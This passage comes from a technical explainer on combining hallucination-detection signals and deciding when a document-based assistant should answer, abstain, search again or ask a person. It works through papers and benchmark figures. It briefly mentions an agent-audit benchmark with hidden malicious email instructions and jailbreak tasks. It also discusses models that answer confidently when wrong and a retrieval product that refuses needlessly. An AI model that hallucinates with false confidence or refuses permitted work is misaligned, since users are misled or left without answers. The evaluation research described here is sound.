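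With subtraction, the result depends on a weight that someone has to choose. At w = 0.4, the flagged answer's confidence falls to 0.71, just above the assistant's threshold of 0.70, while at w = 0.6 it falls to 0.62 and the answer fails. A weight of 0.79 would match the odds result in this case, but it would lower a starting confidence of 0.98 by 0.37, whereas updating the odds lowers it by only 0.12. It would also make any confidence that started below 0.37 negative, so the builder would have to set those results to zero.

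Subtraction does work on the logarithm of the odds. The natural logarithms of 9 and 8 are 2.20 and 2.08, and their difference, 0.12, converts back to a confidence of 0.53.

The odds rule also works with a converted score instead of a yes-or-no flag. The factor is then

factor = [p / (1 − p)] / [base rate / (1 − base rate)]

The wrong answer about annual leave had a converted score of 0.60 and a starting confidence of 0.90. The factor is 1.5 divided by 1/9, or 13.5. Dividing the starting odds of 9 by this factor gives odds of 0.67, which is a confidence of 0.40. Multiplying 0.90 by 1 − 0.60 gave 0.36.

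### Detectors that make the same mistakes

Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same error rates, and it flags the answer too. If the detectors are independent, the company can divide the odds by 8 again, which lowers the confidence to 0.12. If the second detector only copies the first, its flag adds no information, and the confidence should stay at 0.53.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates this kind of double counting with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The paper's model combines many indicators of whether a system is conscious, and it treats them as independent to keep the calculation manageable. To limit double counting, it groups related indicators under a shared heading, so that they affect the final result only through that heading. A company could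 similarly merge all its entailment-based scores into one before combining it with other signals.

Hallucination detectors can agree for many reasons. They may use the same entailment model or the same retrieved passages, and two judge models may have learned the same wrong fact. A detector can also use some of the same evidence as the starting confidence. For instance, if the search finds the wrong policy, the retrieval score may still be high and the answer may still pass the entailment check.

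Most pairs of detectors are partly correlated, so the company has to count how often they agree. The counts for 1,000 labelled answers might look like this.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Share sound | Confidence if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 70 | 40 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Only the first flags | 10 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Only the second flags | 10 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Neither flags | 10 | 760 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

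Each detector still catches 80 of the 100 hallucinations and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound answers. Treating the detectors as independent causes a small error when only one flags an answer, but a large error when both do. It also underestimates the hallucination rate among answers that neither flags, giving 0.5% instead of the actual 1.3%, a difference lost in rounding.

Logistic regression can learn this overlap from the labels. Fitted to the counts above, with k as the number of flags, it gives:

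probability of hallucination = 1 / (1 + e^(4.20 − 2.41k))

When both detectors flag an answer, the confidence is 0.35, close to the observed 0.36. Each flag multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 11 compared with a pass. If the detectors were independent, each flag would multiply the odds by 36.

A company without enough labels could use only the strongest flag. This method can't count the same evidence twice, but here it would give 0.53 when both detectors flag, which is too high. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) lists more refined methods for sources that may overlap, including some that divide each source's error into an independent part and a part it may share with other sources. According to the paper, methods designed to be safe under unknown overlap are too cautious as a result.

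A simpler option is to combine the flags with "or" or "and". *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested both rules with two uncertainty scores, CF and IG, on a 72-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF alone | 0.929 | 0.885 | 0.907 |
| IG alone | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.914 |
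| Flag if both flag | 0.929 | 0.866 | 0.896 |
| Flag if either flags | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.923 |

Flagging an answer when either score was high worked best, but the gain was small because the two scores mostly missed the same hallucinations. If their misses had been independent, this rule would have caught about 99% of hallucinations instead of 92%.

The high precision also depends on the test set, because the published figures imply that about 82% of the answers in it were hallucinated. At the policy assistant's base rate, the "either" rule's precision would be only about 22%.

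### Weighted averages

Many systems take a weighted average of their signals. Bouchard and Chauhan use one in their tuned ensemble, which turns every signal into a confidence score between 0 and 1 and calculates

confidence = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. To set the weights, a company needs answers that people have marked right or wrong. A program tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best AUROC, then chooses a threshold. Alternatively, it can choose the weights and the threshold together to get the best F1.

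The researchers tested the ensemble on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 15 extra samples per question. The table gives F1 for answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early model. Here F1 measures how well a score identifies correct answers, not hallucinated ones.

| Questions | Best single score | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| NQ-Open, real searches | 0.57 | 0.57 |
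| AI2-ARC, school science | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CSQA, common sense | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SVAMP, simple arithmetic | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| PopQA, facts about named things | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The ensemble clearly beat the best single score only on GSM8K. The comparison slightly favors the single scores, because the researchers picked the best one for each benchmark after seeing the results, whereas a company would have to choose one beforehand. Still, these results don't suggest that adding signals will make a good detector much better.

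A weighted average can't fall below its lowest component, however many detectors agree. Suppose the company averages the starting confidence of 0.90 with scores of 0.53 from two detectors. The result will be between 0.53 and 0.90, even if the detectors are independent and the correct figure is 0.12. The advantage is that a duplicated signal can't push the result to an extreme.

#### Confidence-aware routing

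Nandakishor (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement*, uses a weighted sum to score a question before the model answers it:

C = w₁C_sem + w₂C_conv + w₃C_learned

C_sem is the similarity between the model's final hidden state and another model's embedding of the question, after a small network converts one format to the other. C_conv is the variance of the hidden states in the first half of the model's layers divided by the variance in the second half. C_learned is the output of a network trained to predict confidence from the final hidden state. The system then uses C to choose how to answer the question.

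These signals are on different scales. C_sem ranges from −1 to 1, while C_conv is a ratio with no upper limit, so a few extreme values could dominate the sum. Anyone who uses the formula should first convert the signals to a common scale.

The combined score had an F1 of 0.82, against 0.76, 0.72 and 0.69 for the individual signals. However, the evidence is weak, because the model had only 360 million parameters and Nandakishor trained the scoring networks on 72 examples. The results table also contains an error. It lists a detection rate of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.61 for the baseline, but a detector that finds 42% of hallucinations can't have an F1 above 0.59, even with perfect precision.

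The training examples may also have taught the system to recognize types of question. Most of the high-confidence examples were about facts and technical concepts, while the low-confidence ones included requests for personal information and predictions. A question such as "what is my personal email address" scored below 0.20. That is useful, but an ordinary question about annual leave would probably score well even if the model then wrote "ten days". Such a score could therefore supply the starting confidence c, which a detector that examines the finished answer could then lower.

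#### Hallucination Risk Scoring

A medical system can use some signals to decide whether an answer needs work and others to decide how to fix it. The system in *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Kapadia and Masum, 2026) computes five measures of uncertainty from a medical language model's first answer. One group of measures, the decision layer, determines whether to escalate the answer. The other, the guidance layer, directs a GPT model that adds clinical knowledge to the answer.

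This separation is sensible because a signal can show what is wrong with an answer well without reliably measuring risk. If the system added such a signal to the penalty, it might escalate sound answers.

Kapadia and Masum tested the system on three sets of biomedical questions and report an increase in safety of up to 38%. That figure comes from the most sensitive threshold, and a threshold that escalates fewer answers would bring a smaller benefit. Entropy was the main signal that distinguished escalated answers from the rest. Kapadia and Masum also report that no configuration made results worse, but a rule called Revert Baseline enforces this, so this result isn't evidence that the GPT model's changes were always good.

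### Capping the score

An average can hide one severe failure among many good scores. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a cap. It examines the record of what an AI agent did and gives ten scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The overall trust score is a weighted sum. Instruction integrity (whether the user's request reached the model unaltered) and the correctness of tool outputs have the largest weights, 0.15 each. Tool faithfulness, which measures whether the final answer matches what the tools returned, has a weight of only 0.08.

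In one of AgentAudit's examples, a tool returns a fare of $5,000 and the model reports $1,000. If that answer scored 0 for tool faithfulness and 100 for everything else, the weighted sum would be 92. AgentAudit therefore caps the overall score at 30 if the score for tool faithfulness, security or execution integrity (whether the agent took the expected steps) is 29.9 or lower.

The cap strongly affected the published results. The researchers ran five models once on each of nine tasks, and 5 of the 45 runs scored exactly 30. Two of these were GPT-5 runs, one on a task with malicious instructions hidden in an email and one on a jailbreak task. GPT-5 averaged 80.6 over all nine tasks, compared with 95.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Without the two capped runs, GPT-5 averaged 95.0, so they account for most of the difference between the models.

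Two runs are too few to show that one model is less trustworthy than the other, particularly since Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that another run could change an individual score and that they have not yet calibrated their weights against data.

A cap also makes the overall score very sensitive to small changes near the cutoff. With all other scores at 100, a tool faithfulness score of 30 gives an overall score of 94.4, while 29.9 gives 30. Judge models aren't precise enough for a tenth of a point to mean anything. To reduce this sensitivity, a pipeline can lower the cap gradually over a range of scores or get a second verdict on any score near the cutoff.

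For the policy assistant, a cap would suit a check that is almost never wrong, such as a program that finds that an answer cites a policy number that doesn't exist. It would be a poor fit for the main detector, because more than half of the answers that detector flags are sound. (At a threshold of 0.70, updating the odds already comes close to a veto, since a flagged answer passes only if its starting confidence was at least 0.95.)

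### A penalty with the wrong sign

A plausible signal can point the wrong way. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, describes a system that answers a question from retrieved passages, estimates its confidence and retrieves more passages if the confidence is low. The estimate combines three signals:

confidence = 0.70 × S₁ + 0.05 × S₂ + 0.25 × S₃

S₁ is the model's certainty, measured by token probabilities or by agreement among three samples. S₂ is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and of the evidence. S₃ is the variance of the relevance scores that a ranking model gives to the retrieved passages. The program clips the total to the range from 0 to 1.

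Kamthan originally subtracted S₃, the variance of the relevance scores, on the theory that a wide spread indicated uncertain retrieval. On 200 HotpotQA questions answered by Claude Haiku, this penalty had an AUROC of 0.427, worse than guessing. Adding the variance instead raised the AUROC to 0.573. Kamthan's explanation is that a wide spread is a good sign because it means the ranking model could clearly separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

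The corrected sign is not well established either. With 200 questions, about a third of them answered correctly, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.573 runs from 0.49 to 0.66, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The table gives the AUROC of each signal in four tests of 200 questions, with S₃ as a reward.

| Test | S₁, certainty | S₂, similarity | S₃, variance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
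| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

On the Qwen model, the variance would have worked better as a penalty. Whether it should be a penalty or a bonus may depend on the model, or these small differences may be due to chance.

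The combined score also did worse than certainty alone in every test. If both sets of figures come from the same answers, the system would have ranked its answers better without the other two signals. The combined score was still useful. On TriviaQA, 58% of Claude Haiku's high-confidence answers were correct, compared with none of its 61 low-confidence answers, though most of that difference probably came from S₁.

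The similarity signal predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.35, so Kamthan gave it a very small weight. Reversing the signal would raise its AUROC to 0.65, which is better than the variance signal's, but it would be a mistake to do so without finding out why the original did worse than chance. The tests counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation, so "Wichita, Kansas" was wrong when the reference was "Wichita". Longer answers may resemble the evidence more closely and also fail this test more often. If so, the reversed signal would predict which answers are wordy rather than which are hallucinated.

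### Fitted models

A fitted model learns the direction and weight of each signal from labelled answers, so nobody has to guess them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression to combine an entropy measure, such as semantic entropy, with a probe trained to predict whether the language model's answer would be correct.

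Semantic entropy and the probe complement each other because semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, but the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. Across four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the two signals was only 0.34 to 0.54. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama (0.88 against 0.81), while the probe did for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84).

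Across three sets of questions, combining the probe with entropy usually ranked answers better than entropy alone and came closer to the target error rate. On biomedical questions, for example, Ministral-8B had to decline almost every question to reach an error rate of 15% using entropy alone. Adding the probe made lower error rates possible. The main exception was semantic entropy on a harder set of medical questions, where the probe didn't reliably help the system meet its targets.

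Phillips and colleagues trained the probe and the logistic regression on the same answers. The probe's scores were therefore more accurate on those answers than they would be on new ones, so the regression probably gave them too much weight. The researchers limited this by restricting the size of the weights. A company can avoid it by training the probe on one part of its labelled answers and the regression on another.

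#### QueryProof

Fitting a model doesn't guarantee an improvement. Lee (2026) found this in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* with QueryProof, a system that answers business questions by having a 7-billion-parameter model write database queries. QueryProof checks each query before running it and the result afterwards, and returns an answer only if both checks succeed.

Lee first estimated confidence with a hand-weighted formula that combined signals the system recorded while running the query. On the development questions, most of the returned answers got the same score. They had all passed the same checks, so their signals were nearly identical. Isotonic regression then gave every answer the same probability.

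Lee then replaced the formula with a logistic regression based on four features: the number of tables the query joined, its length, the number of attempts to repair it, and the number of problems the checks had found. The last feature got no weight because the system never returned an answer with unresolved problems. The model therefore mostly measured how complicated the query was.

The final test included only 37 returned answers, 24 right and 13 wrong. Lower is better in every row below.

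| Measure | Hand-weighted formula | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.164 | 0.436 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.189 | 0.337 |
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.336 |

The first measure is the average error rate as the system answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Random ordering would give about 0.35, so the fitted model ranked the answers worse than chance. Neither method produced good probabilities. Giving every answer a 65% chance of being right, the actual share of correct answers, would have produced a Brier score of 0.228, although nobody could have known that share in advance.

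Lee attributes the fitted model's failure to its training data, which included only questions that the database could answer. All 13 wrong answers in the test were to questions that the system should have declined or asked the user to clarify. A question with no valid answer can still produce a short, simple query.

These figures come from only 37 answers, so they can't show that hand-weighted formulas are generally better. Many of the answers were also similar, because the questions came from ten templates. But the cause Lee identifies could affect any pipeline. If the policy assistant's fitted model is trained only on questions that the policies cover, its confidence scores may be meaningless when an employee asks about something else. The labelled answers should include answers to questions that the policies don't cover.

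Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression, but it did worse than most of the individual scores, so they reported only the weighted average. A company should therefore compare any fitted model with its best single signal and with a simple average, on answers it didn't use for fitting.

### Missing scores

Detectors sometimes fail to return a score. A judge model may ignore the required format, a provider may stop supplying token probabilities, or a check may take too long. Some programs then fill in 0.5 because it looks neutral, but at a base rate of 10%, a converted score of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a hallucination by 9, slightly more than a real flag does. A formatting error would then lower the policy assistant's confidence from 0.90 to 0.50, or to 0.45 if the program combines the scores by multiplication.

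In an odds update, the neutral value for a missing signal is the base rate, here 0.10, which leaves the confidence unchanged. In a weighted average, the builder should drop the missing signal and rescale the other weights to add up to 1.

A missing score is also different from an uncertain verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan give 0.5 to the reply "I am not sure", which is reasonable because the judge has evaluated the answer. If the program also gives 0.5 to replies it can't read, nobody can later tell the two apart. The company should first rerun the check and, if that fails too, record the score as missing.

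*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) has a more formal way to represent a lack of evidence. Each source divides its opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Two sources then combine as follows:

combined belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Each source's belief has more influence when the other source is uncertain. If the second source is missing, its belief is 0 and its uncertainty is 1, so the formula returns b₁ unchanged. In the paper's detector, when an entailment model finds neither support nor contradiction, its uncertainty is high and the other evidence largely determines the result. The formula assumes that the sources are independent. Counting a source with an uncertainty of 0.20 twice lowers the combined uncertainty to 0.11 without any new evidence.

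A missing score can indicate a higher risk of hallucination, because checks may fail more often on long or unusual answers, which may also be riskier. Suppose 40 of the company's labelled answers have no score and 10 of those are hallucinated. At that 25% rate, the odds of a hallucination are three times the usual odds, so a missing score should lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75. A fitted model can learn this adjustment if the builder adds a yes-or-no input for whether the score was missing.

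Where a mistake could injure someone, the safest choice is to treat a missing score as the worst possible one. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* describes agents that must state their confidence after every output. If the number is missing, the system sets it to 0 and requires a human review. Kamthan's code also returns 0 when token probabilities are missing. The other two signals can then contribute at most 0.30, which is below the threshold of 0.60, so Kamthan's system keeps retrieving passages until it reaches its limit. This wastes computation if the only problem is that the provider doesn't supply token probabilities, so Kamthan uses agreement among samples for such models.

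### Removing one signal at a time

To find out whether a signal is worth keeping, the company can refit the combination without it and compare the two versions on answers it didn't use to fit either one. Testing a signal alone, as Kamthan did, helps check its direction but doesn't show whether it adds anything to the others. Nandakishor's three signals together beat each one separately, but nobody tested whether two would have done just as well. Lee didn't remove QueryProof's components one at a time either, so it is unclear which of its checks mattered.

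Overlapping signals can make this test misleading. In the earlier table of counts for two detectors, predicting the base rate for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.090. Either detector alone lowers it to 0.062, and both together lower it to 0.052. Removing one detector raises the score by only 0.010, so someone might conclude that neither matters much, but removing both raises it by 0.038. The company should test removing similar signals together as well as separately.

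If the test contains only 30 hallucinations, a drop in recall from 80% to 77% means that the detector missed one more of them. Bootstrapping the test answers for the versions with and without the extra signals shows how often the apparent benefit disappears. If it disappears often, the simpler version is usually the better choice, since every extra signal can also go missing or change when a provider updates its model.

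## Deciding whether to answer, abstain, search again or ask a person

The policy assistant now has a single estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Whether it should show an answer with a confidence of, say, 0.75 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. A wrong mileage rate costs an employee a few euros, but a wrong answer about a work visa could lead to someone losing their job.

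### The answer-or-abstain rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention earns 0. If c is the probability that an answer is right, showing it earns on average

c − k(1 − c)

This is at least 0, the value of abstaining, when

c ≥ k/(k + 1)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good (k = 1), the assistant should answer when its confidence is at least 0.50. At k = 4 the threshold is 0.80, and at k = 9 it is 0.90. The company's threshold of 0.70 makes sense if k is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. If the company chose 0.70 because it sounded reasonable, it can check whether it thinks a wrong answer does about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

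The table applies the rule to the assistant's 1,000 answers, of which the detector flags 170.

| | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 900 | 100 | 800 | 500 |
| Withhold the flagged answers | 810 | 20 | 790 | 730 |

Suppose a correct answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts k points. Withholding the flagged answers gives up 90 correct answers to avoid 80 wrong ones, so it raises the score only if k is more than 90/80, or 1.125. With the same detector, withholding gains 230 points at k = 4 but loses 10 at k = 1. If k is above 40.5, showing even the answers that pass lowers the score, because the 20 errors among them subtract more points than the 810 correct answers add.

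Abstaining is rarely worth exactly 0. If it is worth a points, the threshold becomes (k + a)/(k + 1). An employee who gets no answer may have to phone the personnel department, so a might be −0.2. At k = 4, this lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.76. The company can also set a higher k for visa questions than for mileage questions.

### Error penalties in tests of language models

Exams have long used penalties for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that tests of language models should do the same. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so k is 0 and a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose that each question state a confidence target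 t and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, which is the same rule solved for k. (They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The same four researchers developed the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. They call a question "open rubric" if it tells the model how the test scores errors and abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it got just 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. When the question said that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower score under ordinary marking was due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

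The researchers also tested a simple detector on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice, and the system abstained if the model judged its two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | With the detector | Score at k = 1, rule stated | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
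| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the detector if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they penalized errors. Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the detector, raising GPT-5's score at k = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models were still far too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the detector, so they would have done better to decline every question.

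The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely say how serious an error would be for them. The company therefore has to choose k itself and either put the rule in the model's instructions or apply it to the finished answer.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how a system would perform at every confidence threshold. To draw one, the company sorts its labelled answers from most to least confident. For each share of questions the system might answer (the coverage), the company then calculates what share of those answers are wrong (the risk). Suppose the policy assistant's final confidence gives these results for 1,000 questions.

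| Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 4 | Score at k = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.8% | 492 | 480 | 420 |
| 70% | 10 | 1.4% | 680 | 650 | 500 |
| 83% | 20 | 2.4% | 790 | 730 | 430 |
| 90% | 45 | 5.0% | 810 | 675 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 800 | 500 | −1,000 |

A company that will accept a risk of 2.5% can read off a coverage of 83%. One that has to answer 90% of questions can see that 5% of its answers will be wrong. If the company knows k, it can convert any point on the curve into a score:

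score per question = coverage × [1 − (k + 1) × risk]

The best coverage in the table is 90% at k = 1, 83% at k = 4 and 70% at k = 19. So the confidence estimate is still somewhat useful at k = 1, but only for withholding the worst 100 answers, compared with 170 at k = 4.

The average risk can make extra coverage look safer than it is. When coverage rises from 83% to 90%, the average risk rises only from 2.4% to 5.0%, but 25 of the 70 added answers (36%) are wrong. Adding them is worthwhile only if k is below 1.8.

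If the risk stays well above zero at the low-coverage end of the curve, the system makes errors with high confidence, and no threshold will remove them without also removing most of the good answers. That part of the curve is based on very few errors, only four here, so small differences there are weak evidence.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the measure on which QueryProof's fitted model did badly. A smaller area is better, but a model can reduce its area by being more accurate overall, even if its confidence scores are no better at separating correct answers from errors. Like AUROC, the area depends on how the confidence scores rank the answers, not on the scores' actual values. A model that gives every answer a confidence between 0.98 and 0.99 can have the same area as one that uses the whole scale, yet a threshold of 0.80 would accept all of the first model's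 errors.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

A company that knows k can calculate its score directly, but a researcher comparing models for many different users doesn't have a single k. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average over many error costs instead. Their Behavioral Alignment Score takes every threshold t from 0 to 1, sets the cost of an error to t/(1 − t), and assumes that the system answers whenever the model's stated confidence s is at least t. A correct answer earns 1 point at every threshold up to s, and a wrong one pays the penalty at each of those thresholds. Averaged over all thresholds, this gives

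score if right = s

score if wrong = s + ln(1 − s)

An answer with a stated confidence of 0.90 scores 0.90 if it is right and −1.40 if it is wrong. At 0.99, the scores are 0.99 and −3.62, so the higher confidence adds only 0.09 to the score for a right answer but takes about 2.2 from the score for a wrong one. The expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected score. A model that never answers scores 0.

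Wu and colleagues asked 12 models to answer questions and give a confidence level for each answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all 12 had positive scores, from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, all 12 had negative scores, from −0.48 to −3.86, so a user who relied on the models' stated confidence would have done worse than a user who didn't consult the models at all.

The Behavioral Alignment Score also differed between models that were nearly equal on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same calibration error (68% and 69%) and area under the risk-coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74). Llama's Behavioral Alignment Score was lower (−2.97 compared with −1.26) because more of its wrong answers had a confidence close to 1.

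Isotonic regression, fitted on separate labelled answers, raised the SimpleQA scores of five models to between 0.00 and 0.03. This is a large improvement, but a model that never answered would score almost as well. The models could answer few of the questions correctly, so their calibrated confidence was mostly low. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each also helped, raising Llama's score from −2.97 to −0.25 without labels.

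The averaging assumes a particular balance between the harm of errors and the value of correct answers. Half of the thresholds are below 0.5, where an error loses fewer points than a correct answer earns, and only a tenth are above 0.9. A hospital would want to give the high thresholds more weight, which the method allows. Confidence also has to be capped below 1, because a single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would make the average minus infinity. Moving the cap from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the largest possible penalty from 3.6 to 5.9, so scores with different caps aren't comparable.

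### Asking a person

Suppose each correct answer saves an employee ten minutes, which the company counts as 1 point. A review takes three minutes, so it deducts r = 0.3 points. The reviewer releases correct answers and blocks hallucinated ones. If c is the assistant's confidence that an answer is correct, sending the answer to the reviewer is worth c − r points on average. This beats abstaining if c is above r, and beats showing the answer unchecked if c is below 1 − r/k, where k is the number of points lost for showing a wrong answer. At k = 4, the assistant should abstain when its confidence is below 0.30, ask the reviewer between 0.30 and 0.925, and answer without review above that.

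Reviewing the 170 flagged answers subtracts 51 points and recovers the 90 sound ones, which raises the total at k = 4 from 730 to 769. At k = 1 the total becomes 829, more than the 800 from showing everything. So a detector that isn't accurate enough to justify withholding answers may still be good enough to choose which ones a person should check. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would subtract 300 points and leave a total of 600.

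These figures assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer releases one in ten of the hallucinated answers, those 8 errors subtract 32 points at k = 4, which removes most of the gain. A reviewer who corrects bad answers instead of blocking them could add up to 80 points, before subtracting for the extra time.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from Indeed, the job-search company. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) estimates how far to trust a judge model from the analysis the judge writes before its verdict. The method measures how many of the judge's steps agree with its verdict, how one-sided the claims are, and how many of its quotations appear in the source. A logistic regression combines these measures with simple features, such as length and hedging words, into a confidence score. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

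The table shows what happened when the system sent the least trustworthy verdicts to people. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, checked text that another model had written about job seekers and vacancies.

| What the judge checked | Accuracy of all verdicts | Verdicts sent to people | Errors caught | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the job seeker | 83.0% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 95.3% |
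| Details of the job | 83.7% | 22.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |
| Relevance of skills | 88.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 96.8% |

(The other figures in the first row imply an accuracy of about 94% for the remaining verdicts, slightly below the published 95.3%.)

By these numbers, people had to check 1.5 to 2.4 verdicts for each error they found, compared with 2.1 answers for the policy assistant. Results on new data would probably be a little worse, because Qi and colleagues used the threshold that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, apparently on the same data. That threshold also doesn't account for costs, so a company would need to choose its own. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. On three public benchmarks, the method's AUROC with the same judge was 0.66 to 0.80.

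The method misses errors in which the judge's reasoning is consistent but wrong. One analysis used an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge claims from FEVER, a public set of claims to check against Wikipedia. In 59% of the judge's errors, at least 80% of its reasoning steps agreed with its verdict. Reviewers who see only doubtful verdicts would rarely see these errors.

### Declining when the documents have no answer

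An assistant that works from documents should decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested whether commercial products decline in such cases. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and their employer, CustomGPT.ai, and asked 1,000 factual questions three times each. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions. They scored the products at k = 4 and counted any answer to those 18 questions as wrong, even if it was true.

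| Product | Correct | Declined | Answered when the documents had no answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 4 | Score at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 17% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

When the products answered, they were about equally accurate, at 97% to 98%. They differed mainly in how often they declined. Google's product answered the most questions correctly but came second at k = 4 and last at k = 9, because it answered almost everything. It answered many of the 18 unsupported questions correctly from what the model had learned in training. The model would have no such knowledge of a company's private policies, though the study didn't test private documents.

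CustomGPT.ai's product, by contrast, declined too often. In 289 of its 334 refusals, the answer was in the documents. These needless refusals put it last at k = 4, although the difference between it and Google's product there could be due to chance. At k = 1, they put it at an even greater disadvantage relative to the others.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to decline if the documents had no answer, but discovered afterwards that CustomGPT.ai's product had never received this instruction. Eighteen questions are also too few to distinguish OpenAI's product from CustomGPT.ai's, though enough to show that Google's behaved differently. None of the products was told about the penalty, so the scores reflect their default behavior.

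### Searching again

In 258 of CustomGPT.ai's 289 needless refusals, the search had returned no sources. A second search with different wording might have found the right document, and if so, the system should have tried one before declining. AB-RAG's extra retrieval follows the same idea.

Another search is worthwhile if it is likely to raise the score by more than the deduction for searching. The first draft about annual leave had a confidence of 0.36, so without another search the assistant would abstain and score 0. Suppose a second search deducts 0.05 points and has a 60% chance of producing a draft with a confidence of 0.95. At k = 4, giving that draft as the answer would score an average of 0.95 − 4 × 0.05, or 0.75. If the assistant abstains whenever the search fails, the average gain from searching is 0.60 × 0.75 − 0.05, or 0.40 points.

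Repeated attempts also give a bad answer more chances to get past the detector. Suppose no policy covers a question, so every draft is hallucinated. If the detector misses 20% of such drafts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three drafts will pass is 49%. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat each failed draft as evidence that the library may not contain an answer.

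### Telling the model what errors cost

A company can also give the model the payoffs and let it decide whether to answer, instead of applying the rule to a finished answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. With these payoffs, a model should answer when its confidence is at least 0.70. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether it would have been right.

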